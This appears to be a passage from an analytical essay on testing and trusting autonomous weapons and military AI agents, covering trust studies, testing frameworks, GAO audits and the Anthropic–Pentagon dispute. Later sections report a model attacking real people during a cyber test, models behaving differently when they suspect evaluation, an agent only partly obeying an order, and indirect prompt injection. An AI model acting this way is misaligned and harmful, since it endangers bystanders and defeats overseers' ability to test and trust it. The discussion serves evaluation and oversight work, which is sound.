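Armies send soldiers to war even though soldiers can panic, misjudge and disobey. If a drone attacked the wrong vehicle half as often as human crews did, it would seem odd to reject it just because nobody understood why it selected the targets it did.

A defender of the argument can reply that human mistakes are easier to anticipate. Soldiers can often see that a comrade is exhausted or frightened, and they can ask what he is doing. A thousand drones with the same software may also all make the same mistake, while one soldier's mistake tends not to be repeated by the others.

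These replies don't address the fact that soldiers regularly depend on strangers. A platoon that calls for artillery may never have met the gunners and may know nothing of their individual values. It trusts the army's training, discipline and rules. In a large army, much of the trust that Roff and Danks describe as thick may really be trust in institutions. Independent testing and honest certification might give soldiers a similar reason to trust a drone.

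This would be confidence in a system of checks, and it would be only as good as the checks. Roff warned the Carnegie Council about trust that passes from one party to another, as when people accept a product because they assume a big technology company's well-paid engineers know what they are doing. Gunnery instructors have long experience of how people behave when things go wrong, but nobody has comparable experience with weapons that make their own plans.

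### When familiarity breeds too much trust

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites Roff and Danks but also notes that people already tend to trust highly complex systems too much, and that greater sophistication could worsen this. If so, handlers and joint training might increase soldiers' trust without improving their judgement.

Konaev and colleagues describe an experiment with 25 pilots in a flight simulator. When an automated alert warned of an engine fire, all 25 shut the engine down, although the other engine readings were normal. They also missed 55 per cent of other automation failures, such as wrongly loaded altitude clearances. The more experienced pilots were less likely to detect failures. The study was small and the automation fairly simple, but other research in aviation and health care also found that people tend to follow automated advice.

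According to Konaev and colleagues, training can make people less complacent, because they learn how reliable a system normally is, or it can make them rely on the system too much, as it did with the Patriot crews in 2003. A handler who had seen 500 uneventful missions might be the least likely to suspect a fault. People also often start with high expectations of a machine, then trust it less than it deserves after seeing it make an error.

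This evidence counts against "more autonomy, less trust" as a prediction of how soldiers will feel. They might trust a flexible weapon far more than they should, especially after months of treating it somewhat like a dog. But the evidence doesn't refute the claim that they lack good grounds for that trust. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine trusted the alert without understanding what had caused it. Joint training, like a fair field trial, should therefore include deliberate failures.

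### What soldiers say about trusting machines

Galliott and Wyatt (2020) point out that earlier writers generally assumed soldiers would support autonomous weapons more than civilians do. Their survey of 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen gave little support to that assumption. According to Government Executive, a significant majority of respondents were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons. The benefits respondents found most persuasive were safety, accuracy, reliability and less harm to civilians and friendly forces.

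In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) tested what affects officers' trust in military AI. He gave nearly 100 officers at two American war colleges nine scenarios each, randomly varying nine features of the AI system. The officers gave more than 800 ratings of their trust in the system, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust was higher when the system was non-lethal, precise and supervised by people, and when its use complied with international law. It fell sharply when the system carried out lethal operations autonomously. One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

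Lushenko then repeated the experiment with nearly 500 officer cadets, who trusted the systems more than the officers did. They were also more willing to accept mistaken identifications, particularly when a system contributed most to the mission. Users' trust is therefore a poor guide to whether a weapon is safe for bystanders. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) lists military personnel, the public and allies as the groups whose trust armed forces need, but omits the civilians living where the weapons would strike.

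These results fit the claim that autonomy reduces trust, but they don't show that unpredictability is the reason. Officers may instead object to machines that kill without supervision. The samples were also unrepresentative, and the scenarios were hypothetical. Lushenko defined trust as a belief that a system will perform as expected, which is thin trust. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether understanding a weapon's reasons would have changed anyone's mind.

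Officers may also support weapons they don't trust. Danks told Increment that armies have a strong reason not to use autonomous weapons unless they really trust them, because the person who deploys one is responsible if it goes wrong. But Lushenko (2023) found in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that war-college officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it. He suggests they supported it because they expected it to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it.

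American soldiers' requests are a better guide to what might earn their trust. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected four questionnaires between December 2023 and September 2024, some straight after field exercises. In the two largest, 88 people wrote about lethal autonomous weapons and 140 rated statements about battlefield robots. Respondents generally welcomed such weapons as a way to increase a unit's power, but didn't see them as possible teammates or "battle buddies".

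They wanted to know how a weapon told friend from foe, and how often it had succeeded and failed on similar missions. The first question is close to asking why the weapon acts, and the second is about its reliability. Those who would make decisions about a weapon most wanted direct experience of it in many difficult scenarios, followed by the accounts of soldiers who had such experience. Mezzacappa and colleagues say commanders should also get test results from disinterested third parties. These would help correct for personal experience, which persuades people even when it covers too few missions to prove much.

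Two smaller questionnaires, with 22 and 10 respondents, asked how confident an AI system would have to be before a soldier acted on its report. The average answers were between 70 and 80 per cent. Those figures could mislead a designer, because a system's stated confidence can differ from its accuracy. A recogniser could report 80 per cent confidence that each of 100 objects was a tank when only 60 of them were.

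Most of this research asks about imaginary weapons. The research on calibrated trust by Mezzacappa and colleagues comes closer to real use. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events:

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top wargame | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with a few, then with more |
| Demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
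| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and a four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Used real systems with simulated munitions over three weeks |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used networked sensors and weapons in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones, or used an armed four-legged robot |

The researchers built the virtual environment partly from mistakes that people and machines had made in the wargame and the live exercise. At the force-on-force exercise, 11 members of one platoon answered questions about trust before and after training, after the platoon's missions, and after the company's missions. Repeating the questions could show how trust changes with experience.

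The questionnaire needs more work. The researchers applied factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers vary together, to the results from three events. Three of the groups made sense, covering whether the device worked and followed the plan, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. A fourth contained positive statements about trust but ran in the opposite direction. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

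At the live-fire event, the researchers divided the drone users into groups whose drones had different levels of success, to see how this affected trust. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users aligned its weapon and finished a round of practice. The researchers were still analysing the data in 2025.

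## Testing military systems built on language models

The machines in those trust studies did narrow jobs, such as dropping a training round or aiming a gun. Armed forces are now also buying systems built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can respond to almost any written request. A commander could ask one to plan an attack, summarise a week of intelligence or find a unit with spare fuel lorries. Testers can't list everything such a system might receive or do. The American manual on operational testing doesn't yet cover these systems.

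### Advisers and weapons

The publicly known military systems built on language models mostly advise people and are not weapons. In June 2026 the Department of Defense launched Agent Network, which uses AI to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the department was not publicly known, as of April 2026, to be using any frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) in an autonomous weapon.

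Two papers propose ways to test military systems built on language models, but neither tests a weapon. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) discusses five hypothetical systems, all of which advise commanders. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes eight hypothetical drones that watch a river crossing, though its proposed tests would also cover orders to attack.

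Software built on a language model that advises officers presumably needs no senior review under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, as long as a person selects the targets. Its bad advice can still kill people, for example if a tired officer approves a plan that sends armed drones to the wrong village. If the software chose the targets and sent them straight to the drones, the software and drones together would arguably be an autonomous weapon.

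### What changes for testers

Suppose the army puts a language model between the commander and the drones that hunt targets. The commander types, "Find the tanks that left the depot last night, but keep the drones off the main road." The model looks up recent reports, checks the weather and the available drones, and drafts a search area and time limit for the commander to approve. Engineers call this an agent, meaning a model plus the software that gives it memory, access to other programs and the ability to carry out a series of steps. The agent advises the commander on how to use the weapons, in this case the drones.

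Unlike the drone's recogniser, which always receives a picture, the agent receives text and then decides what else to read. Two runs of the same test may therefore use different information, which makes it harder to work out what caused a bad plan. In an attack known as indirect prompt injection, an enemy plants instructions in a document the agent is likely to find, and the model may follow them. Checking the document's format would not reveal the attack.

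The agent also takes many steps. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, a 50-step plan has a 61 per cent chance of containing no errors. Real agents correct some mistakes, while others lead to further errors, so testers have to examine the whole sequence. The final plan could look sensible even if the agent cancelled another unit's drones to make it work.

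Access to other software makes the number of possible sequences of actions very large. An agent with ten programs can make five calls in 100,000 different sequences, not counting differences in what it enters into each program. Engineers may also connect another program after testing ends.

Finally, the agent can produce different plans from the same order. Suppose it draws a box across the main road in 1 run out of 50. A single test would miss this mistake 98 per cent of the time, and testers would need to run that order 149 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the agent remembers earlier sessions, its behaviour may also change during those weeks of testing, even without a software update.

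### A framework for command and control

Command and control is the work of directing forces: setting aims, giving orders and adjusting them as events unfold. Richard and colleagues examine tests of AI for this work along eight dimensions. For the drone-planning agent, these would be roughly:

| Dimension | What testers would ask |
|---|---|
| Functional performance | Does it draft workable missions? |
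| Non-functional performance | Is it fast enough, and does it work with the army's other systems? |
| Robustness | Does it cope with missing, false or unfamiliar reports? |
| Behavioural stability | Are its plans consistent between runs, sessions and updates? |
| Differential performance | Does it plan worse for some units or regions? |
| Security | Can an enemy manipulate its model, programs or memory? |
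| Safety | Does it avoid harm outside the agreed limits? |
| Human–machine teaming | Do officers know when to rely on it and when to overrule it? |

Testers would ask these questions when they test the components, when they test the assembled system, and while the system is in service.

The paper is mainly about the reasoning that connects test results to a decision to field the system. If an agent does well in 500 exercises, people may conclude that it will do well in a war. That conclusion depends on eight assumptions, which the paper sorts into four groups.

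One group is about whether testers can specify the system's behaviour and inputs well enough to sample them. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit to a different support area. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before that attack begins. A tester who sorts cases by type might count both as "unit reassignments" and test only the harmless one.

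An agent built on a language model may also change its behavior after it has been tested. For example, an agent that tracks ships near a naval task group may record its own guesses along with real sightings and pass both to the next watch officer. The stored guesses affect what the agent does next, but since nobody has changed the software, no rule triggers a new test.

Richard and colleagues also question whether testing each part of a system shows how the whole will behave. One agent might plan supplies, another strikes and a third reconnaissance. Each plan might be sensible but follow a different timetable, and the conflict would appear only when a coordinating agent combined them. They also cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which produced it less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

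The last assumption is that a person can supervise the system. An officer who approves nearly every recommendation may do so because the agent is good or because approval has become a habit. The paper recommends recording how often officers reject recommendations, and why.

It proposes making narrower claims as a remedy. Testers probably can't show that the drone-planning agent "plans safely", but they might show that it drafts acceptable missions for one unit over farmland. A separate program could reject any box that touches a road before the order reaches a drone. Like the drone's own limits on area and time, that rule would be short enough for people to read and check. Testers could also keep a frozen copy of the agent, give it some of the same inputs as the one in service, and check whether their outputs diverge.

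Some evidence about a system can be gathered only after it enters service, so the paper treats fielding as a decision that officials revisit. Test results would have an expiry date, and someone would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. This seems sensible for a system that proposes plans for people to check, but riskier for a weapon, because officials might learn of a flaw only through an unintended engagement.

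Testers can have another language model grade the thousands of recorded runs. The paper advises using such graders to find cases worth a closer look, not to certify a system. It cites research in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

Richard and colleagues based the framework on 240 testing practices extracted from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and on interviews with about a dozen experts whom they knew personally. They ran no tests of their own, so their work is good evidence of gaps in the published methods but not of how often military agents fail. Classified programmes may have filled some of those gaps. They also leave human supervision largely unassessed, because assessing it requires methods from research on human behaviour. This is a large omission, since armed forces usually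 offer human supervision as the main safeguard for systems that give advice.

### Does the agent understand its orders?

An agent that interprets ordinary language can misread an order, unlike a drone that follows a programmed route. To address this, Sahoo proposes Interpretive Alignment Testing, which an army would carry out before deployment. A panel of operators writes typical orders in the words they would use, and records exactly what each order means. A separate team then invents misleading circumstances for each order, such as false intelligence reports, faked sensor data or planted instructions.

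The agent receives every order in both clean and manipulated circumstances. Evaluators work out how it understood each order from what it does and, where available, from its written reasoning. They score the distance (d) between the intended and understood meanings from 0, for a perfect match, to 1, for complete divergence. For n readings, the result is:

score = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

The agency buying the system sets the minimum score. Suppose it requires 0.8 from the drone-planning agent, and the evaluators record these distances:

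| Order | Intended meaning | Clean | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Watch the crossing until dawn" | Observe only, with no attacks | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Keep the drones off the main road" | No box may touch the road | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| "Go after the tanks by the barns" | Search within 500 metres of the barns | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| "Call it off" | Cancel every mission, including drones in flight | 0.00 | 0.05 |

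The clean distances average 0.05, for a score of 0.95, and the manipulated distances average 0.30, for a score of 0.70. All eight average 0.175, for a score of about 0.83, so the agent passes.

The agent passes even though a planted report falsely claiming that the road was closed to civilians led it to draw a box across the road. Adding easy orders would hide the mistake further, since 99 perfect readings and one complete misreading give a score of 0.99. Sahoo avoids this problem elsewhere in the same framework with a live "control quality" score, which takes the lowest of six measures, including this one, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part. The same principle would favour reporting an agent's worst reading along with its average, and setting separate limits for orders where a misreading could kill someone.

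The distances are also hard to measure. Sahoo doesn't define how to calculate them and acknowledges that the measures still need calibration. If the evaluators had rated the mistake about the road 0.6 instead of 1, the overall score would have risen to about 0.88 even though the agent did the same thing. Two officers may disagree about what an order means. Testers could ask a second group of officers to interpret the same orders, to see how much of the distance comes from unclear writing.

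A system can also interpret an order correctly and still fail to follow it fully. In Sahoo's scenario, a commander tells the surveillance drones to ignore a suspected false target. One drone acknowledges the order but redirects only 40 per cent of its sensor time. The framework measures this separately by dividing the change in behaviour by the change the commander wanted. The scenario's numbers are invented, so they illustrate the method but do not show that it works.

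### When the model recognises a test

Testers of any weapon worry that trials differ from war, but a language model may also detect the difference and behave differently because of it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before their release. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as people intend.

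Suppose the drone-planning agent ignores a commander's limits in 0.1 per cent of runs when it suspects a test, and in 5 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of trials, testers should expect to see this failure rate:

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5% = about 0.3%

If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of real missions, the rate in war is:

0.10 × 0.1% + 0.90 × 5% = about 4.5%

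The agent would fail about fifteen times as often in war as in the trials, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. It would help to look only at the runs in which the agent didn't suspect it was being tested, but 1,000 trials would include only about 40 of them. Even if all 40 went well, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 7 per cent.

The 96 per cent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves better in tests. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway, and these were not military trials. A better measure would be how much the suspicion changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, but that the company gave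 little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its assessment.

A military agent might also mistake a real war for an exercise and be careless with real lives. During a British cyber security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated.

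Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the scenario wasn't real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the test was obvious. Testers could make tests harder to recognise by replaying inputs from real operations, which presumably contain fewer signs of a test than invented scenarios do.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

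Whether language models are reliable enough for weapons became part of a legal dispute in 2026. The Department of Defense had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk.

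Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was about the technology's current limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones. A company that builds a model has seen many of its failures and may know about weaknesses that a customer's tests would miss.

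The government's argument was mainly about authority. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that the armed forces face uncertainty if a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful uses. Supporters can also point out that a weapon permitted by contract would still need testing under Directive 3000.09 and, unless an exemption or waiver applied, senior review before it reached the battlefield.

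Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August a federal court in San Francisco set aside one designation, calling the government's record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the department's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November. A presidential memorandum in June had already ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict the government's use of their AI, while allowing limited waivers (Freedberg, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic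 debacle*, 2026).

Neither ruling shows whether a language model could work reliably in a weapon. No such weapon is publicly known, so neither side can cite a public record of how one performs. Amodei's statement is a developer's judgement, not a trial result. Reliability would also depend on the whole weapon, since engineers could place strict limits on the same model or none. The directive requires testing to provide sufficient confidence before fielding, so the burden of proving that the weapon works would fall on the department, not Anthropic.

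The department has a stronger claim than a company to make the final decision, because it answers to elected officials. That authority would be easier to accept if independent testers had full access to the model and to what its developer knows about its failures, and if the department set the pass mark before seeing the results.

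## Whether the required testing is carried out

Independent testers can give officials good evidence about a weapon only if programmes involve them and the department employs enough of them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, published three relevant reports between December 2025 and October 2026. GAO didn't follow an autonomous weapon through its trials for any of them, so the public still can't tell whether any particular weapon received the testing that Directive 3000.09 requires. The reports do describe in some detail the policies, people and offices that the testing depends on.

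### Testers who arrive late

For its December 2025 report, GAO compared the department's test policies with how leading companies develop complicated products. It looked for four practices: involving testers early, testing repeatedly while the design can still change, using digital twins, and collecting feedback from users throughout. The auditors read the binding policies of the department and the armed services but left out guidance, which programmes may ignore. They also visited three test organisations and examined documents from eight programmes, including the F-35 fighter, an infantry combat vehicle and an aircraft carrier.

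The policies reflected these practices mainly for software and urgent purchases. They largely omitted the practices for major programmes and the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. Those two routes account for most of the money. The department planned to invest about $2.3 trillion in 79 major programmes alone.

Officials from nearly half of the eight programmes said they had not asked testers for advice while writing the acquisition strategy, the plan that shapes what the company has to deliver. Air Force testers depend on acquisition officials to obtain a company's models and data through the contract, and they said that leaving testers out of the planning had in some cases added a year to the negotiations.

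GAO acknowledges that the eight programmes don't represent all the others, and it excluded classified ones. None of the eight is known as an autonomous weapon. Commercial practice may also be an imperfect model, since a company's customers don't try to defeat its products. But testers from all three services described some version of late involvement, so that finding doesn't depend on the comparison with companies.

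The Navy objected that GAO had blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not meant to, and that delays have several causes, including technical problems discovered late. This matters for the argument about speed. If a trial shows that the hunting drone attacks buses at dusk, the programme will be delayed by a fault that existed before the trial. Finding the fault a year earlier would have saved time.

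The department accepted most of GAO's 13 recommendations at least in part, but it had not addressed any of them by 12 August 2026, according to a letter from members of the congressional armed services committees published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that the law didn't require and to cut its staff. He said the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, reported that sources also linked the decision partly to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the administration's missile-defence project. Hegseth's critics in Congress say the department has never produced an analysis to justify the cuts.

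GAO audited the results from January to June 2026, using staffing data, documents and interviews. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, of which it had filled 106, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order left 30. GAO gives this breakdown, which accounts for only 89 of the original 126 posts:

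| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office rebuilt its space and cyber teams fastest. The teams for air and land warfare, which would presumably oversee a weapon like the hunting drone, recovered much less. The office also lost a directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff reported a particular shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Someone without that expertise might approve a trial with far too little jamming.

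The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised post rose from about 2.1 before the cuts to about 3.8 in January 2026. These figures are rough because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military personnel.

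Other changes made the remaining work harder. Hegseth ended the office's contractor support within seven days. The contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, also managed the department's raw test data, and staff lost access to them for about two months. Staff also had less of the secure office space needed for classified programmes, which probably include some autonomous weapons. The office lost its senior deputy directors, who had ranked roughly level with a two-star general when they disagreed with the services.

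Congress had meanwhile tried to expand the office's work, providing $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 for more oversight of middle-tier programmes. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes. Published accounts don't show how the office spent the money or how many of these programmes it would have overseen without it, so its effect is unclear. The office's staff told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some of the operational and live-fire tests that major programmes have to do.

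That loophole could matter a lot for autonomous weapons, because the department wants cheap drones quickly. If a middle-tier drone was not on the oversight list, the service that wanted it would also decide whether its tests were good enough.

GAO concluded that the cuts limit how broadly and deeply the office can oversee testing. According to the staff, they also raise the risk that troops will receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. Documentation matters because soldiers can often work around a weakness they know about, for example by not launching the drone at dusk. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. The staff who described the risk had just lost many colleagues, so they were hardly neutral. Still, they know the work best, and the staffing figures don't depend on their opinions.

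A confirmed case might take years to appear. Outsiders would struggle to find one now that the office's annual reports are no longer on its website, although the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, keeps an archive. Congress told the office to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, but it had not done so by May.

### What ten AI projects can show

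The third report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, concerns the department's rules for "responsible AI". These come from a 2021 memorandum whose six tenets cover areas including oversight, verification and monitoring. The memorandum is weaker than Directive 3000.09. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, told NPR that it shows what the department thinks people should do, but isn't a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

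GAO sent a survey to ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition, the same kind of task as the hunting drone's recogniser, but not all of them were weapons. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The most relevant answers were:

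| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified risks; 4 had not |
| Requirements | 4 said theirs were not aligned with the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

Six of the ten offices had identified risks, which is arguably a good sign. Every military system has risks in operational use, so these offices had at least looked for them. The four that had identified none are more worrying, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked properly. According to Czyz, some of the ten projects were at an early stage.

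The answers about requirements are harder to excuse, because testers check a system against its requirements. If nobody writes down that the hunting drone must let its operator abort a dive, testers may never measure whether it does. Early in a project, a team might reasonably not know the details of future monitoring. The same answer would be a serious problem for a nearly finished weapon, because Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring before an autonomous weapon can pass the review for fielding.

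The ten projects GAO surveyed are too few to show how common any of these problems is. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. If GAO had picked the ten at random, three answers of "don't know" would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects, or roughly 25 to 250 of the 378. The actual uncertainty is greater, because GAO didn't design the survey to represent the whole department.

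A small sample can show that a problem exists, and is fairly likely to reveal a common one. If a fifth of all projects had some fault, ten random projects would include at least one example about nine times out of ten. A fault that affected one project in a hundred would probably not appear. The survey recorded what officials said about their own projects, so GAO would have needed test records to learn whether the seven who expected monitoring had a workable plan for it.

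Some of the review's findings concern the whole department, so they don't depend on the sample. The council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The division in charge of the subject had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials didn't expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan remained unfinished. These findings make it less surprising that officials were unsure what the tenets required of them.

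Two of the written answers describe practical obstacles. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps reported that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems. The Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data and algorithms of companies' proprietary models. Testers had made much the same complaint as the Air Force to GAO for the December report.

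The department agreed to write a charter for the council and to address the staffing problem. It had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR.

### The case for speed

Hegseth thinks delay is the greater danger. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, he described military AI as a race in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Two months earlier, when he announced an overhaul of how the department buys weapons, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

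Long development times are a good argument for this. According to GAO's December report, major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from about 10 in 2019. A drone that took 12 years would meet jammers and camouflage that its designers had not anticipated, and its early test results would also be out of date. While the army waits for new weapons, soldiers have to fight with what they already have.

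Suppose the hunting drone would save 20 soldiers a month in a war, and currently makes a wrong attack in 1 mission in 200. Testers want another six months to improve it. If the army instead flew 1,000 missions a month during that time, it would save 120 soldiers and make about 30 wrong attacks. Commanders would disagree about whether to accept that. The answer depends on whether the drone hit empty lorries or full buses, and on how many mistakes the army's existing weapons would make in the same six months. A test report that counts only the wrong attacks omits the 120 soldiers saved, which commanders would also have to weigh.

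The example assumes that the army is at war. In peacetime, a six-month delay leads to soldiers' deaths only if a war starts before the drone is ready, although a visible lack of weapons might also make a war more likely. Hegseth compared two risks without estimating either. His claim could be right for some weapons and wrong for others. Delaying either a jammer or a drone that selects its own targets leaves troops exposed, but fielding the drone too early endangers bystanders much more than fielding the jammer too early.

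His distinction between acquisition risk and operational risk is also blurred, because one can lead to the other. Buying a weapon before it is ready may waste money, which is an acquisition risk, but the weapon may also fail in battle or strike friendly troops, which is an operational risk. Buying quickly reduces operational risk only if the weapon works well enough, and someone has to check that it does.

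Speed does not always require less testing. The companies that GAO studied move quickly partly because they test early and often. DOT&E supports the department's push for speed, and in its March 2026 report it proposed to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between company, developmental and operational tests, and to use data from every stage, including the early operational use of basic versions. That plan is less credible because it needs skilled people to combine evidence of very uneven quality, and DOT&E has just lost most of its staff.

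### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new military command to speed up the use of drones and other robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the plan. A four-star officer would lead the command, and the Pentagon wants it to reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The team setting it up was to issue directions on careers in robotics by 4 December, consult Congress about powers to buy equipment by the end of the month, and send President Trump a proposed commander by 7 January.

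Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. The planners say that if it doesn't, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

The command's approved mission is to work with industry to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, while "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission statement doesn't mention testing, but this proves little because such statements are short and the directive would presumably apply to the command as it does to the rest of the department. The command might even help with testing. Roff complained that the military lacks people who can test autonomous systems, and new careers in robotics could supply some.

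The risk is that one organisation would help to build the weapons, be accountable for how quickly they arrive, and decide whether they are ready. The planning team reports directly to Hegseth, who has called speed of delivery the department's organising principle. A commander whose success depends on how many weapons are delivered by October 2027 will find it hard to hold back 5,000 drones because they tested poorly at dusk. DOT&E exists to make it easier to hold weapons back, but it would need to have the drones on its oversight list and staff free to examine them.

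### Ukraine and testing in combat

Supporters of faster fielding often point to Ukraine, where drone makers talk directly to the units that use their products. When Russian forces change their jamming, a company may send new radios or software within weeks. No test range has an enemy with as much reason to defeat the weapon, or operators under as much strain. Combat also produces far more flights. A large army might fly the hunting drone on 1,000 missions in a week, which would take a test range more than three months at ten flights a day.

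Ukraine still has checks before a weapon reaches the front. Its defence ministry normally codifies a new weapon, giving it a stock number and clearing it for military use, before buying it in quantity. The government simplified the required trials after the 2022 invasion. Units can also get some equipment through volunteers or buy it themselves. Since July 2025 Brave1, a government body that supports defence technology, has run a scheme called Test in Ukraine, in which foreign companies send their products, train Ukrainian troops online and receive reports from the front. Much less is publicly known about whether any of these routes sets a limit on how often a weapon's software may choose the wrong target.

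That gap may have mattered less than it seems, because most Ukrainian drones that use AI appear to be semi-autonomous. An operator picks the target, and software guides the last part of the flight if jamming cuts the link. When that software fails, the drone usually misses, and soldiers notice, complain and get an update. The hunting drone's worst failure is hitting the wrong vehicle, perhaps many kilometres behind the front, with nobody watching. Ukraine's experience is therefore strong evidence that combat improves radios, airframes and guidance, but much weaker evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

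### What combat use can hide

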